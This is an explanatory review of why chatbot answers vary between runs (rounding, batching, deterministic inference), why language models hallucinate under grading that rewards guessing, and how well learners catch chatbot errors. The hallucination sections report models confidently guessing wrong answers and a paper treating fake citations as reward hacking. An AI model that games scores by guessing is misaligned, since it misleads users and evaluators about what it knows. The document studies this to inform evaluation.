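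Performance may also vary with the time of day. Tschisgale and Wulff (2026), in *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, gave a fixed version of GPT-4o the same physics task ten times every three hours from August to October 2025. Over 6,930 runs, it earned 63% of the available credit on average, with no upward or downward trend. But its scores rose and fell in patterns that fit a daily rhythm that varied by day of the week. Together, these patterns explained about 20% of the variance in the ten-run averages and shifted the expected score by up to 14 percentage points between peak and trough.

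Chauvin and colleagues tracked the same version of GPT-4o at OpenAI over those months and found no change. The two results are compatible because Chauvin and colleagues compared one 24-hour period with the next, which would average out a daily cycle. Tschisgale and Wulff suggest that companies may save computing power when demand is high, but they did not test this. Their result comes from one task and one older model, and many of the swings they describe were no larger than the chance differences often found between batches of ten runs. Still, if a researcher makes all 100 runs in one afternoon, the results may not represent the model's answers at other times.

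With newer models, the amount of reasoning can also change. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) compared runs from June and August under the same fixed version name. The model reasoned before answering in 59% of the June runs and in all runs in the August set-up.

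## Why identical requests can give different text

Greedy decoding often gives different text for identical requests, even though it makes no random choices and the model has not changed. The differences start with how computers add numbers.

### Rounding and the order of addition

A computer keeps a limited number of significant digits and rounds off the rest. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which the AI company published in September 2025, illustrates this with three-digit numbers. The sum of 1,230 and 23.4 is 1,253.4, but a computer with room for three digits stores 1,250. Because it rounds after every addition, the order of the additions can change the total:

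$$(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20} = 0, \qquad 0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20}) = 0.1$$

On the left, 0.1 is lost to rounding because it is so small compared with $10^{20}$. On the right, the two huge numbers cancel first, so 0.1 remains.

Language models usually run in 16-bit arithmetic, which saves memory but rounds coarsely. In BF16, a common 16-bit format, the next number after 1 is about 1.0078. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. If the computer adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.0043, and the total of 1.0043 rounds up to 1.0078. If it adds 0.0016 to 1 first, the result rounds back to 1, and adding 0.0027 leaves it at 1. In 32-bit arithmetic, both orders give the same total.

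A model's score for each candidate token comes from a long chain of sums, so adding the numbers in a different order shifts the scores slightly.

### How a small shift changes the answer

Most of these shifts have no visible effect. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, ran questions through four open models 50 times and recorded the probabilities of the ten leading candidates for each token. About 90% of the probabilities varied by less than 0.01 percentage points, and only about 1% varied by as much as 5 points. The large variations occurred where several candidates had a real chance. With two candidates, a small change $\delta$ in the gap between their scores changes the leading candidate's probability $p$ by about

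$$p(1-p)\,\delta$$

This is 0.25δ when the candidates are tied at 50%, but only about 0.01δ when the leader has 99%.

Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so a shift in the probabilities changes its choice only if a different token becomes the most probable. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, two runs produced the same text until the next word could be "know" or "have". "Know" led by 49.75% to 43.91% in one run, while "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64% in the other. After that, the model was predicting each token from different text in the two runs, so the answers diverged.

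In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests one at a time and then again on a busy server. The two answers to each request typically matched for hundreds of tokens, but after the first difference they hardly matched at all.

Chu, Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *MarginGate*, found such switches at only 0.3% to 1.3% of steps in five open models, but a worked solution takes hundreds of steps to generate. If each step had an independent 0.5% chance of a switch, a 300-token answer would have a 78% chance of at least one. Some switches may be harmless, such as swapping "know" for "have", but swapping "pinned" for "fixed" in a beam problem would change the result.

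### Effects on test scores

Yuan and colleagues measured how much such switches affect accuracy. They ran four open models with greedy decoding in 12 set-ups, which combined two types of graphics processor (GPU), two GPU counts (two or four), and three batch sizes. The table shows the standard deviation, in percentage points, of accuracy on a 30-problem mathematics competition across the set-ups.

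| Model | 16-bit (BF16) | 16-bit (FP16) | 32-bit (FP32) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 6.00 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0 |

The two DeepSeek models generate long reasoning before they answer, so a switch has more chances to occur and can affect more text. FP16 rounds more finely than BF16 but did not always give steadier scores.

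The standard deviation of 9.15 points is large partly because the test has only 30 problems, each worth 3.3 points. A score decided by 30 coin tosses would have almost the same standard deviation. On a test with 500 problems, the same model's accuracy in BF16 varied by only 1.04 points, even though more than 90% of its answers were worded differently in at least one set-up. In 32-bit arithmetic, only 2.2% of its answers differed in wording.

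These results matter most to researchers who repeat a test on different equipment. A student who asks the same service twice may see more or less variation, depending on how the company runs it. The models were also small, with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

### Batches that change with load

The software that runs language models rarely adds up results from a GPU's cores in the order they arrive. Thinking Machines Lab argues that a common explanation for differing text is incomplete. That explanation, which the lab quotes in wording that also appears in Yuan and colleagues' paper, is that the cores finish in an unpredictable order and the computer adds up their results as they arrive. When a GPU multiplies the same two tables of numbers 1,000 times, however, every result is identical to the last digit. If a server received exactly the same set of requests again, it would compute exactly the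 same scores.

A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, which grows and shrinks with traffic, and the software picks the fastest way to divide the work for each batch size. A large batch has enough sums for every core to calculate whole ones. In a small batch, some cores would otherwise be idle, so the software splits each sum between several cores and then adds their partial results. Splitting a sum changes the order of addition, which changes the rounding. The number of other users can therefore affect the answer, although their text does not leak into it.

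Rounding still causes the differences in scores. The analysis explains why the order of addition changes between runs. It is consistent with Yuan and colleagues' measurements, because changing the batch size or the GPUs can also change the order.

Thinking Machines Lab tested this explanation by sending the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different texts, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. From the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Both are correct, since Queens is part of the city. When the company replaced the standard routines with ones that always add numbers in the same order, all 1,000 texts were identical. This is strong evidence that batching caused the variation in that set-up,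 although the test used only one model and one question.

Factors other than batch size can also change the order. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) examines requests sent one at a time, so that other users could have no effect. Answers can still differ if the server reuses cached work on the opening of a prompt, because it then processes fewer tokens in one pass. *Vosti* (2026) adds other time-saving techniques, such as processing a long prompt in pieces, and concludes that a whole serving system has to be deterministic, not just its arithmetic routines.

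Researchers also disagree about how batch size affects variation. Fu and colleagues found more variation with larger batches, while Yuan and colleagues found more with smaller ones. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, 2026) found that the shifts were almost the same size in batches of 2 and 64. In one of its tests on a small model, batching had no effect with 512-token inputs, but with 384-token inputs it shifted the scores at about 54% of steps in batches of 8 or 16. Testing only the longer inputs would wrongly suggest that the system was perfectly repeatable.

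### Remedies and their costs

The most direct remedy is to add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, as Thinking Machines Lab did. This is slower because the software can no longer pick the fastest method for each batch. In the company's speed test with a smaller model, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds normally and 42 seconds with the faster of its two fixed-order versions. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34% for the deterministic mode of SGLang, an open-source program for running models on servers. LMSYS recommends the mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility. It ran its speed tests without caching, as *Same Request, Different Answer* points out, so they do not show how much the mode would slow a service that relies on caching.

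On a shared server, everyone's requests can slow down when one user needs repeatable text. Gond and colleagues ran 11 requests together and got 931 tokens per second. When one of the 11 needed deterministic output, the whole batch had to use slower routines, and the rate fell to about 415. *CoRun* (2026) avoids some of this slowdown by padding batches to fixed shapes, so that the fast routines always add in the same order. It processed 15% to 324% more than fixed-order methods in the same time.

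Higher precision is a simpler way to make switches rare, but according to Yuan and colleagues, 32-bit arithmetic doubles both memory use and running time compared with BF16. Their compromise, LayerCast, stores the model in 16 bits and calculates in 32. It needs 34% less memory than full 32-bit operation, but up to 3.4% of answers still diverged.

Another approach is to generate text quickly and check it afterwards. Gond and colleagues' system recalculates recent tokens in a fixed order before the user sees them. If a token does not match, the system discards it and everything after it, then generates again from that point. More than half of the requests needed no correction. Chu and colleagues check only the steps where the two highest scores are close. Checking 18.56% of steps for one model, 15.05% for another and 49.5% for a third was enough to make every tested answer repeatable. The cut-off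 for "close" has to be set for each model, and success on the tested questions does not guarantee success on others.

Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty tried changing the model instead of the server. They trained a small model with a penalty of

$$\max(0,\; m - g)$$

where $g$ is the gap between its two highest scores and $m$ is the gap they wanted. The penalty is zero once the gap is wide enough. Compared with ordinary training on the same school-level mathematics problems, it reduced token switches by 35%, from 197 to 128. The share of answers that differed between a single request and a batch fell from 53.8% to 38.1%.

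The model's accuracy also fell from 35.94% to 33.06% on 1,319 questions. The training makes near-ties less common but does not shrink the rounding differences, so it cannot guarantee repeatable text. The benefit did not carry over to programming questions, and the researchers trained only models with up to about half a billion parameters.

### Should a model always give the same answer?

Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic CHAOS*, argue that deterministic output does more harm than good. A model assigns probabilities to many possible answers, and showing only one answer hides the model's uncertainty. They report that models which looked perfectly reliable on standard questions often failed when the wording changed, and that some dangerous outputs appeared only after repeated sampling. The GPT-5.1 physics results support their point about uncertainty. One hundred sampled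 runs showed which questions had split answers, whereas 100 deterministic runs would have given a single letter for each question.

However, this objection applies mostly to greedy decoding and single runs, not to fixed-order arithmetic. SGLang's deterministic mode also works above temperature zero, where the same seed gives the same text and different seeds can give different texts. A researcher can use 100 seeds to collect 100 varied answers, and anyone with the same set-up can reproduce each one.

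Variation caused by batching is a poor measure of a model's uncertainty. In the Feynman test, "Queens" and "New York City" were presumably almost tied, since rounding was enough to swap them, yet the result was 992 to 8. That ratio depends on which batches the server happened to form, so it is a poor guide to the probabilities the model assigned. Joshi and colleagues want variation to reflect the model's uncertainty and not "uncontrolled numeric noise".

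The main argument for repeatable text is that other people can check it. In *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft*, Hatta (2026) argues that nobody can audit a trillion-parameter model by reading it, so auditors have to confirm that the stated inputs produce the stated outputs. Hatta is mainly concerned with how companies build models, but the same reasoning applies to a disputed answer. Hydari and Iqbal recommend deterministic runs for testing and for investigating failures. If runs are deterministic and only the prompt changes, any change in the answer must come from that edit. Gond and colleagues think only some work, such as evaluation and auditing, needs determinism, which favours offering it on request over imposing it on every user.

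Repeatable text is no more likely to be correct. If the model's most probable solution is wrong, a deterministic system will give the same wrong answer every time. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty's penalty likewise widens the most probable token's lead over the others, whether or not that token is right. Determinism also applies only to identical input, so rewording the question can still change the answer.

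### What a chatbot user can control

In an ordinary chatbot, sampling probably causes much more variation than rounding does. If two tokens are equally likely, two independent random draws will disagree half the time. If rounding shifts one token's probability from 50% to 52%, the same random draw will give a different token only about 2% of the time.

To repeat a request fairly, a user can start a new chat, paste in exactly the same question and choose the same model and reasoning level. The user can also turn off memory, custom instructions and web search if the service allows it. These steps don't control the batch, the GPUs, the number format or the cache, and the company may update the model at any time.

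Developers who use a company's programming interface have slightly more control. Some models still accept a temperature setting or a seed, but Hydari and Iqbal note that a seed usually cannot remove variation that comes from the company's servers. OpenAI has offered a "system fingerprint", a label that helps developers notice when its systems have changed, but according to Joshi and colleagues, the company promised only "mostly consistent" output.

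Full control over repeatability requires running an open model on one's own equipment, with fixed software versions and a deterministic mode. Anyone who may later need to show what a commercial chatbot answered should save the full text, the date and the model's name, because asking again may not produce the same answer.

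## Why models guess instead of saying they do not know

A user asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, a computer scientist at OpenAI, and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts the model gave three different dates, all wrong. The example comes from *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), which argues that learning to imitate text makes some false statements unavoidable, and that the usual way of grading models then rewards guessing over admitting ignorance. A revised version appeared in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026).

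### Why imitating text produces false statements

A language model first learns to predict the next token across a huge collection of text, a stage called pretraining. Developers then turn the resulting base model into an assistant through further training, called post-training.

Kalai and colleagues relate a base model's errors to a simpler task, judging whether a statement is valid. Imagine a test in which half the statements are valid ones drawn from the same source as the training text and half are plausible errors picked at random. Any language model can take this test, because it assigns a probability to every statement. It passes a statement as valid if that probability is above $1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of plausible errors. The bound is then

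$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{test}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here err is the share of the model's own output that is wrong, $\text{err}_{\text{test}}$ is the share of test statements it misjudges, and $|V|$ is the number of valid statements. The last term, $\delta$, is the difference between the total probability of statements above the cut-off under the model and their total probability in real text.

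The factor of two comes from the two ways of failing the test. The first is to accept an error as valid. Each such error makes up $1/(2|E|)$ of the test, but the model writes it with probability above $1/|E|$, more than twice that share. The second is to reject valid statements. If much of real text falls below the cut-off, a model with a small $\delta$ must put about the same share of its own probability there. Valid statements can account for at most $|V|/|E|$ of that probability, so the rest goes to errors.

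A question about someone's birthday has 364 wrong answers and two valid ones, the right date and "I don't know", so the correction $|V|/|E|$ is about 0.5%. If a model misjudged 10% of the test statements, its error rate would be at least 19.5% minus $\delta$.

The bound assumes training text without errors, and errors in real text would presumably lead the model to make more. It also requires that plausible errors far outnumber valid statements and that $\delta$ is small. Pretraining tends to keep $\delta$ small, because a model with a large $\delta$ could fit the text better just by scaling some of its probabilities up or down. But a model that always replied "I don't know" would make no errors and have a large $\delta$. The bound therefore does not mean that a finished chatbot must hallucinate, since post-training can move the model away from imitating text.

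### Facts that appear only once

Spelling follows patterns that a model can learn from millions of examples, but nobody can work out a birthday from other birthdays, so the model has to have seen it in training. Kalai and colleagues estimate how many such facts a model has missed using a method that goes back to Alan Turing. In this method, the share of a sample made up of items that occur exactly once estimates the chance that the next item will be new. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

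The model may have memorized some of the facts it saw once. Their number matters because it indicates how many others the model never saw. For $N$ training examples, of which a share $s$ are facts seen once, the bound holds with 99% probability:

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; s - \frac{2}{|E|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

In this formula $|E|$ is the number of wrong answers to each question. The third term is large for small collections, about 12 percentage points for a million examples and 1.5 for 100 million. Capitals of countries appear so often that $s$ is close to zero. The bound then sets no minimum error rate for capitals, and models in fact rarely get them wrong.

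### Why a guess beats "I don't know"

Post-training could teach a model to abstain, but most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a chance $p$ of being right, its expected score from answering is

$$p \times 1 + (1-p) \times 0 = p$$

When a benchmark gives no credit for "I don't know" and no penalty for a wrong answer, even a wild guess scores at least as well as abstaining. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth might rate it below a fair answer with factual errors. Developers use such scores to choose between versions of a model, which favours the versions that guess.

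On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and gave no answer to the rest. Ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini ahead, even though it gave more than three times as many wrong answers.

The proposed remedy is to deduct points for errors. With a penalty of $L$, the expected score from answering is $p - (1-p)L$, which is positive only if $p$ is greater than $L/(1+L)$. To make answering pay only above a chosen confidence $t$, the examiner sets

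$$L = \frac{t}{1-t}$$

For $t$ = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3. (The 2025 preprint misprints it as 2.) A model that is 60% sure would average 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points by answering, so it should abstain and score zero.

| Confidence needed ($t$) | Penalty for an error | Expected score when 60% sure | Expected score when 95% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.90 |
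| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | 0.50 |

Earlier versions of the American SAT penalized wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues want examiners to add such penalties to the benchmarks that developers already care about, and to state the penalty in the question itself so that a model can adjust to it. Adding another hallucination test would change little if all the existing tests still rewarded guessing.

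How often a model guesses can depend on one instruction. When told that errors carried no penalty, GPT-5-mini abstained on only 1.5% of questions. Its accuracy rose to 21.8%, but its error rate rose to 76.7%, adding nearly ten wrong answers for each additional right one.

Stating a penalty is not enough to make models cautious, however. The researchers also tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, and all four abstained more as the stated penalty rose. But all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better by declining every question.

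### Which technical errors the theory explains

The theory works well for facts such as an obscure material constant or a clause number in a design standard, which may appear in only a few documents and cannot be worked out by reasoning. The low scores on refrigerant problems in ThermoQA are consistent with the theory.

Rarity in the training data explains invented references less well. Publications tend to appear in many places, such as journal pages and researchers' lists of their own work, so few should appear only once. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database would. That is plausible, but it doesn't help predict how many references a model will invent. Naser found that models cite founding works more accurately than recent ones, which suggests that how often a work appears still matters.

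This explanation fits less well when a model takes a wrong modelling step in a solvable problem. Thousands of texts explain that the ideal work of a compressor must be divided by its efficiency, so the bound for facts seen once does not apply to a model that multiplies instead. The general bound still applies, and Kalai and colleagues include a category for errors that occur because a model represents a problem badly, not because it lacks facts. Their example is counting the Ds in "DEEPSEEK". DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out and found one. However, an engineer cannot tell from this category which problems a model represents badly.

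The grading argument also depends on the model being unsure. On the two mechanics questions where GPT-5.1 always chose the same wrong letter, it must have given that letter nearly all the probability, so a penalty would not discourage the answer. If a model is 95% confident on a group of questions but right on only 40% of them, it will answer even with a nine-point penalty for wrong answers, and lose five points per question on average. For a solvable beam problem, "I don't know" is safer than a wrong answer, but the student still needs the reaction forces.

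### Objections and replies

In *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) argue that every possible language model must hallucinate. Their proof lists all models and all questions, then defines the truth so that the right answer to question 1 differs from model 1's answer, the answer to question 2 differs from model 2's, and so on. Every model therefore gets at least one question wrong. They add that no algorithm can solve some problems, such as deciding whether any given program will ever stop running.

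Kalai and colleagues reply that a calculator with a fixed list of questions and answers would never hallucinate if it responded "I don't know" to everything else. This is compatible with the proof, which shows that no model can answer every question correctly and counts "I don't know" as a failure. The proof also relies on correct answers chosen to make the models fail, so it gives no error rate for a statics course. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, likewise rejects the claim that hallucinations are inevitable. It also rejects the hope that better accuracy will end them, because some questions are unanswerable however capable the model is.

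*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) makes the more practical criticism that Kalai and colleagues name both inability and incentive as causes of false answers but do not separate them by experiment. A model may answer falsely because it cannot detect that it lacks the fact, or because training has rewarded it for answering anyway. Penalizing false answers helps much more in the second case. The paper tries to separate the two causes by comparing questions about obscure but real facts with questions that have no answer, and describes this as a complement to the theory, not a correction.

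The right penalty also varies with the task. Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that tests AI models, agrees that leaving errors unpenalized encourages guessing, but notes that in programming it is useful for a model to make attempts that might fail. Kalai and colleagues accept that some errors do more harm than others, and contrast an invented meaning for an acronym with a false capacity limit for an elevator. They also concede that users rarely say how confident they want a model to be, and that sorting replies into right, wrong and abstained ignores hedged answers and the size of an error. Under that sorting, a beam reaction that is 3% off would count the same as one with the wrong sign.

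The evidence is weakest on whether grading rules led models to guess. Guessing raises scores as a matter of simple arithmetic, but Kalai and colleagues did not train two versions of a model under different grading rules and compare how often they guessed.

### How often leading models guess

*AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced a benchmark that penalizes wrong answers. Its questions test recall of facts in areas that include engineering, law and health. One of its measures is a "hallucination rate":

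$$\frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong} + \text{partly right} + \text{not attempted}}$$

This rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model failed to answer correctly, not among all its answers. A model that gets 60% of the questions right, gets 10% wrong and declines 30% has a rate of 25% (10 out of 40).

The rates of leading models in late 2026 differ widely. Artificial Analysis reports the two Gemini results below in *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the Claude figure in its October article *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, and the GPT-6.2 Astra figure in its November article *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*.

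| Model and reasoning effort | Published | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | October 2026 | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | October 2026 | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (maximum) | October 2026 | 50% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (maximum) | November 2026 | 59% |

A low hallucination rate alone does not show that a model knows much, since a model that declined every question would score 0%. Artificial Analysis therefore also publishes a net score, which adds points for right answers, subtracts points for wrong ones and does not count abstentions. Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 48. Together with the hallucination rates, these scores imply that Carbon got about 59% of the questions right and 5% wrong, while Opus 5.5 got about 65% right and 17% wrong. Opus 5.5 would therefore lead on accuracy alone, but with a penalty of 3 points for each error, Carbon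 would lead by about 45 points to 13.

Guessing can also fall quickly from one model to the next. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, both at maximum effort, with no loss of accuracy. The company revised the questions in October, so the 51% is not directly comparable with the 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. When the benchmark appeared in November 2025, only four of 40 models had a net score above zero, and the best, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. The October revision removed easy questions, so the rise from 13 to 54 probably understates the progress, though some of that progress comes from greater knowledge rather than less guessing.

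At least one general ranking now discourages guessing. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives accuracy on these questions 10% of the weight in the company's main index and avoiding hallucination 5%. For the model with 60% right, 10% wrong and 30% declined, an extra guess would raise the index only if it had more than about a 65% chance of being right.

### Rewarding abstention in training

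In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) trained two small open models on medical multiple-choice questions, with 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and a fixed reward $r$ for "I don't know". Answering therefore earns a higher expected reward than "I don't know" only when the chance of being right is above $(1+r)/2$. The results for Qwen-3-4B follow that rule fairly well.

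| Reward for "I don't know" | Answering pays above | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training, option not offered | – | 67.5% | 32.5% | – |
| −0.5 | 25% | 60.6% | 39.3% | 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 60.0% | 33.3% | 6.5% |
| 0 | 50% | 55.7% | 27.0% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 48.0% | 10.3% | 41.0% |

When the reward for abstaining was −0.5, the model never abstained. At that reward, answering has the higher expected score whenever the chance of being right is above 25%, which is the chance of a blind guess among four options. With a reward of 0.3, wrong answers fell by 22.2 percentage points compared with the untrained model, but right answers also fell by 19.5 points. That is barely an improvement if an error does as much harm as a right answer does good, but a large one if it does three times as much harm.

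Some of the loss may come from the training itself rather than from abstaining, since accuracy was already down to 60.6% in the setting without any abstentions. The test set had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little.

The other model, Granite-3.3-2B, was much harder to adjust. With a reward of 0 it abstained on 78% of the questions, and with 0.3 it abstained on all of them. On open-ended mathematics problems, which are closer to engineering homework, it said "I don't know" so rarely before training that the rewards had almost nothing to reinforce. The researchers first had to use examples to teach it to abstain. One version of this training cut wrong answers from 50.4% to 26.0%, but it also lowered right answers from 49.6% to 35.0%.

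An instruction can produce a similar trade-off without any training. In *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, Hintsanen (2026) told three older OpenAI models to abstain when the evidence was insufficient. GPT-4o's rate of wrong answers on 50 questions fell from 30% to zero, but the model also declined one of the ten questions it could have answered.

### What happens inside a model

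In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of a model that determine whether it answers or abstains. They tested ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on a mix of answerable questions, questions with no known answer, and reading tasks with necessary information missing. Just before a model produced its first token, they compared its highest score for any token that would begin an answer with its highest score for any token that would begin a phrase such as "I don't know". The difference between the two scores correctly predicted whether the model would answer or abstain in 97.6% of cases.

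This difference was usually smaller for unanswerable questions, so the models' internal activity contained information about whether an answer was possible. On average, that activity still favoured answering on 27% of the unanswerable questions.

To find the components responsible, the researchers attached an adjustable gate to each one and trained the gates to separate answerable from unanswerable questions. They then applied pressure to open or close all the gates, and a median of 5.2% of components had gates that resisted. Those that pushed towards answering tended to act in earlier layers, while those that pushed towards abstaining mostly acted later and were often too weak to reverse the decision. Strengthening the first group enough almost eliminated wrongful abstentions, but strengthening the second group even a thousandfold did not stop the models answering unanswerable questions.

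Removing the components that pushed towards answering made the models answer more often, not less, apparently because those components also help to distinguish the two kinds of question. A small classifier that used the components' signals made the right choice 12.2 percentage points more often than the models did by themselves, and cut wrongful abstentions from 32.0% to 12.7%.

These findings fit the idea that a model may answer a question even when it has information indicating that it should not. Rewards for guessing could produce this behaviour, but the findings do not show that they did. All ten models had undergone post-training, and Nguyen and colleagues did not compare them with their base versions or with models trained under other rewards. An early tendency to answer could equally come from pretraining, since most questions in ordinary text are followed by answers. The study also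 excludes wrong answers to answerable questions, so it does not explain why a model would treat a pinned beam as fixed.

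## Whether learners notice wrong answers, and what it costs them

A student who spots a wrong bending moment loses a few minutes, but a student who misses it may learn the wrong method and use it again in the exam. How often people spot such errors varies widely between experiments, partly because some researchers ask learners to judge an answer while others leave them to decide whether it needs checking.

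### Errors planted in a statistics chatbot

In *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, Li, Song and colleagues (2025) planted factual errors in a chatbot that taught introductory statistics. Each error concerned the topic the learner was studying. The 177 participants, who included college students and other adults, worked through practice problems and asked the chatbot for help when they wanted it. They could also use an online textbook and search engines. Every reply had a button for reporting a problem, and the researchers offered a small bonus to encourage reports.

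Participants had, on average, only about a 15% chance of reporting a chatbot's errors, according to *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025), a Stevens News article from Tiffany Li's university. Those who encountered errors got 25% to 30% of the practice problems right, compared with 60% to 66% for a group whose chatbot made none. Undetected errors also lowered learners' confidence in their own ability.

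Some participants may have noticed an error without reporting it, so the 15% could understate how many noticed. But if many had noticed, their practice scores would probably not have fallen by half. Because the study was quasi-experimental, who encountered errors was not entirely random, and the groups may have differed in other ways too.

The drop in accuracy shows the effect of an error in exactly what a learner is practising, not the average effect of using a chatbot, because real tutoring systems can make far fewer errors. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports that human tutors in a trial in British classrooms found factual errors in only five of the 3,617 messages they checked, all drafted by Google's teaching model LearnLM. *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025) found a higher rate in feedback on a mock statistics exam, where 167 of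 2,389 comments (7.0%) contained errors even though instructors had given the model the correct answers. Many were one-word slips or mistranslations, but some comments explained a statistical concept wrongly, which a student could easily absorb without noticing.

In the chatbot experiment, non-native English speakers and people with less chatbot experience were less likely to report errors. Women and people who knew less about statistics had larger drops in practice accuracy when they encountered errors.

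Some participants said they checked a reply only if it conflicted with what they already knew, which is a poor strategy for beginners because they know too little to notice a conflict. Others said they didn't check because they assumed the chatbot knew better, especially when the topic was new to them. Participants who trusted the chatbot less reported its errors more often. Li suggests that instructors might introduce chatbots only after the first lessons on a topic, when students know the basics and are revising for a test.

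### Four solutions to accept or reject

Deutsch and Oca found much better detection when they asked engineering students directly whether a solution was right. They recruited 38 students at one university who had taken or were taking a course in mechanics or in electricity and magnetism. Each student saw four multiple-choice questions, each with an answer and a short explanation from GPT-5.1. The researchers told the students not to use AI.

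| Question | GPT-5.1's answer | Students who accepted it | Students who rejected it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanics 1 | Wrong | 2 | 36 |
| Electricity 1 | Wrong | 4 | 34 |
| Mechanics 2 | Right | 34 | 4 |
| Electricity 2 | Right | 26 | 12 |

The students rejected the wrong solutions 92.1% of the time and the right ones 21.1% of the time. The second rate is needed to judge whether they could tell the two apart, because a student who rejected every solution would also have rejected all the wrong ones.

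GPT-5.1 had given each of the two wrong answers in most of its 100 runs on that question, so the students used their knowledge of the subject to catch errors they would probably have missed by asking the model repeatedly.

Most of the students said they were highly confident whether or not their judgment was correct, including in several of the six cases where they accepted a wrong solution.

Students who used AI more often judged fewer solutions correctly. The rank correlation, which can run from −1 to 1, was −0.364 (p = 0.025). Deutsch and Oca describe this as lower accuracy in detecting hallucinations. But the score covered all four questions, and 16 of the 22 misjudgments were rejections of correct solutions, so heavy users may have been too suspicious rather than too trusting. The correlation could also arise because weaker students use AI more. Students who felt more confident about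 spotting hallucinations also tended to score lower, but that correlation (−0.301, p = 0.066) could more easily be due to chance.

Rejecting correct answers becomes a bigger problem as models improve. Suppose a model gets 950 of 1,000 answers right, and a student accepts and rejects them at the rates in the survey. The student would reject 46 of the 50 wrong answers but also about 200 of the right ones, so about four out of five rejections would be mistakes. In practice, a student who rarely encountered errors would probably reject fewer answers, both right and wrong.

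A student may also withhold approval simply because a solution is hard to follow. In *Students' Validation Criteria for AI-Generated Physics Solutions* (Suárez and González, 2026), 20 trainee physics teachers tried a problem about the electric field of a charged rod in small groups, then each asked ChatGPT or Gemini to solve it. All 20 AI solutions were correct, but no student accepted one after a first reading. Sixteen leaned towards accepting theirs but wanted to check something, and the other four did not accept theirs.

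Twelve of the 20 students had not reached a consistent result themselves, mostly because of the integrals. One wrote that nobody could know whether the integration steps were right without understanding them. That is a sensible reason for caution, but it doesn't help the student tell a right solution from a wrong one. The exercise also encouraged caution, because the students had begun by listing what they would check in a classmate's solution.

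### Why detection can be 15% or 92%

The two results are compatible because the participants had different tasks. Deutsch and Oca's students knew they had to judge each solution, and the survey had already asked how well they could spot hallucinations. The statistics learners were trying to solve practice problems, so they had to suspect that a particular reply needed checking before they could find an error.

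The measures also differed. A student who guessed on every survey question would reject half of the wrong solutions, whereas a learner who did nothing in the statistics experiment would report no errors. The survey questions were multiple-choice, so students could work out the answer themselves and check whether their letter matched the solution's. The survey students had also studied the subject already, while the statistics participants were still learning theirs.

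The 92.1% comes from only two wrong solutions and 38 volunteers, so harder questions could give a very different rate. The programmers in the Stack Overflow study, who were also asked to judge answers, missed 39% of the wrong ones.

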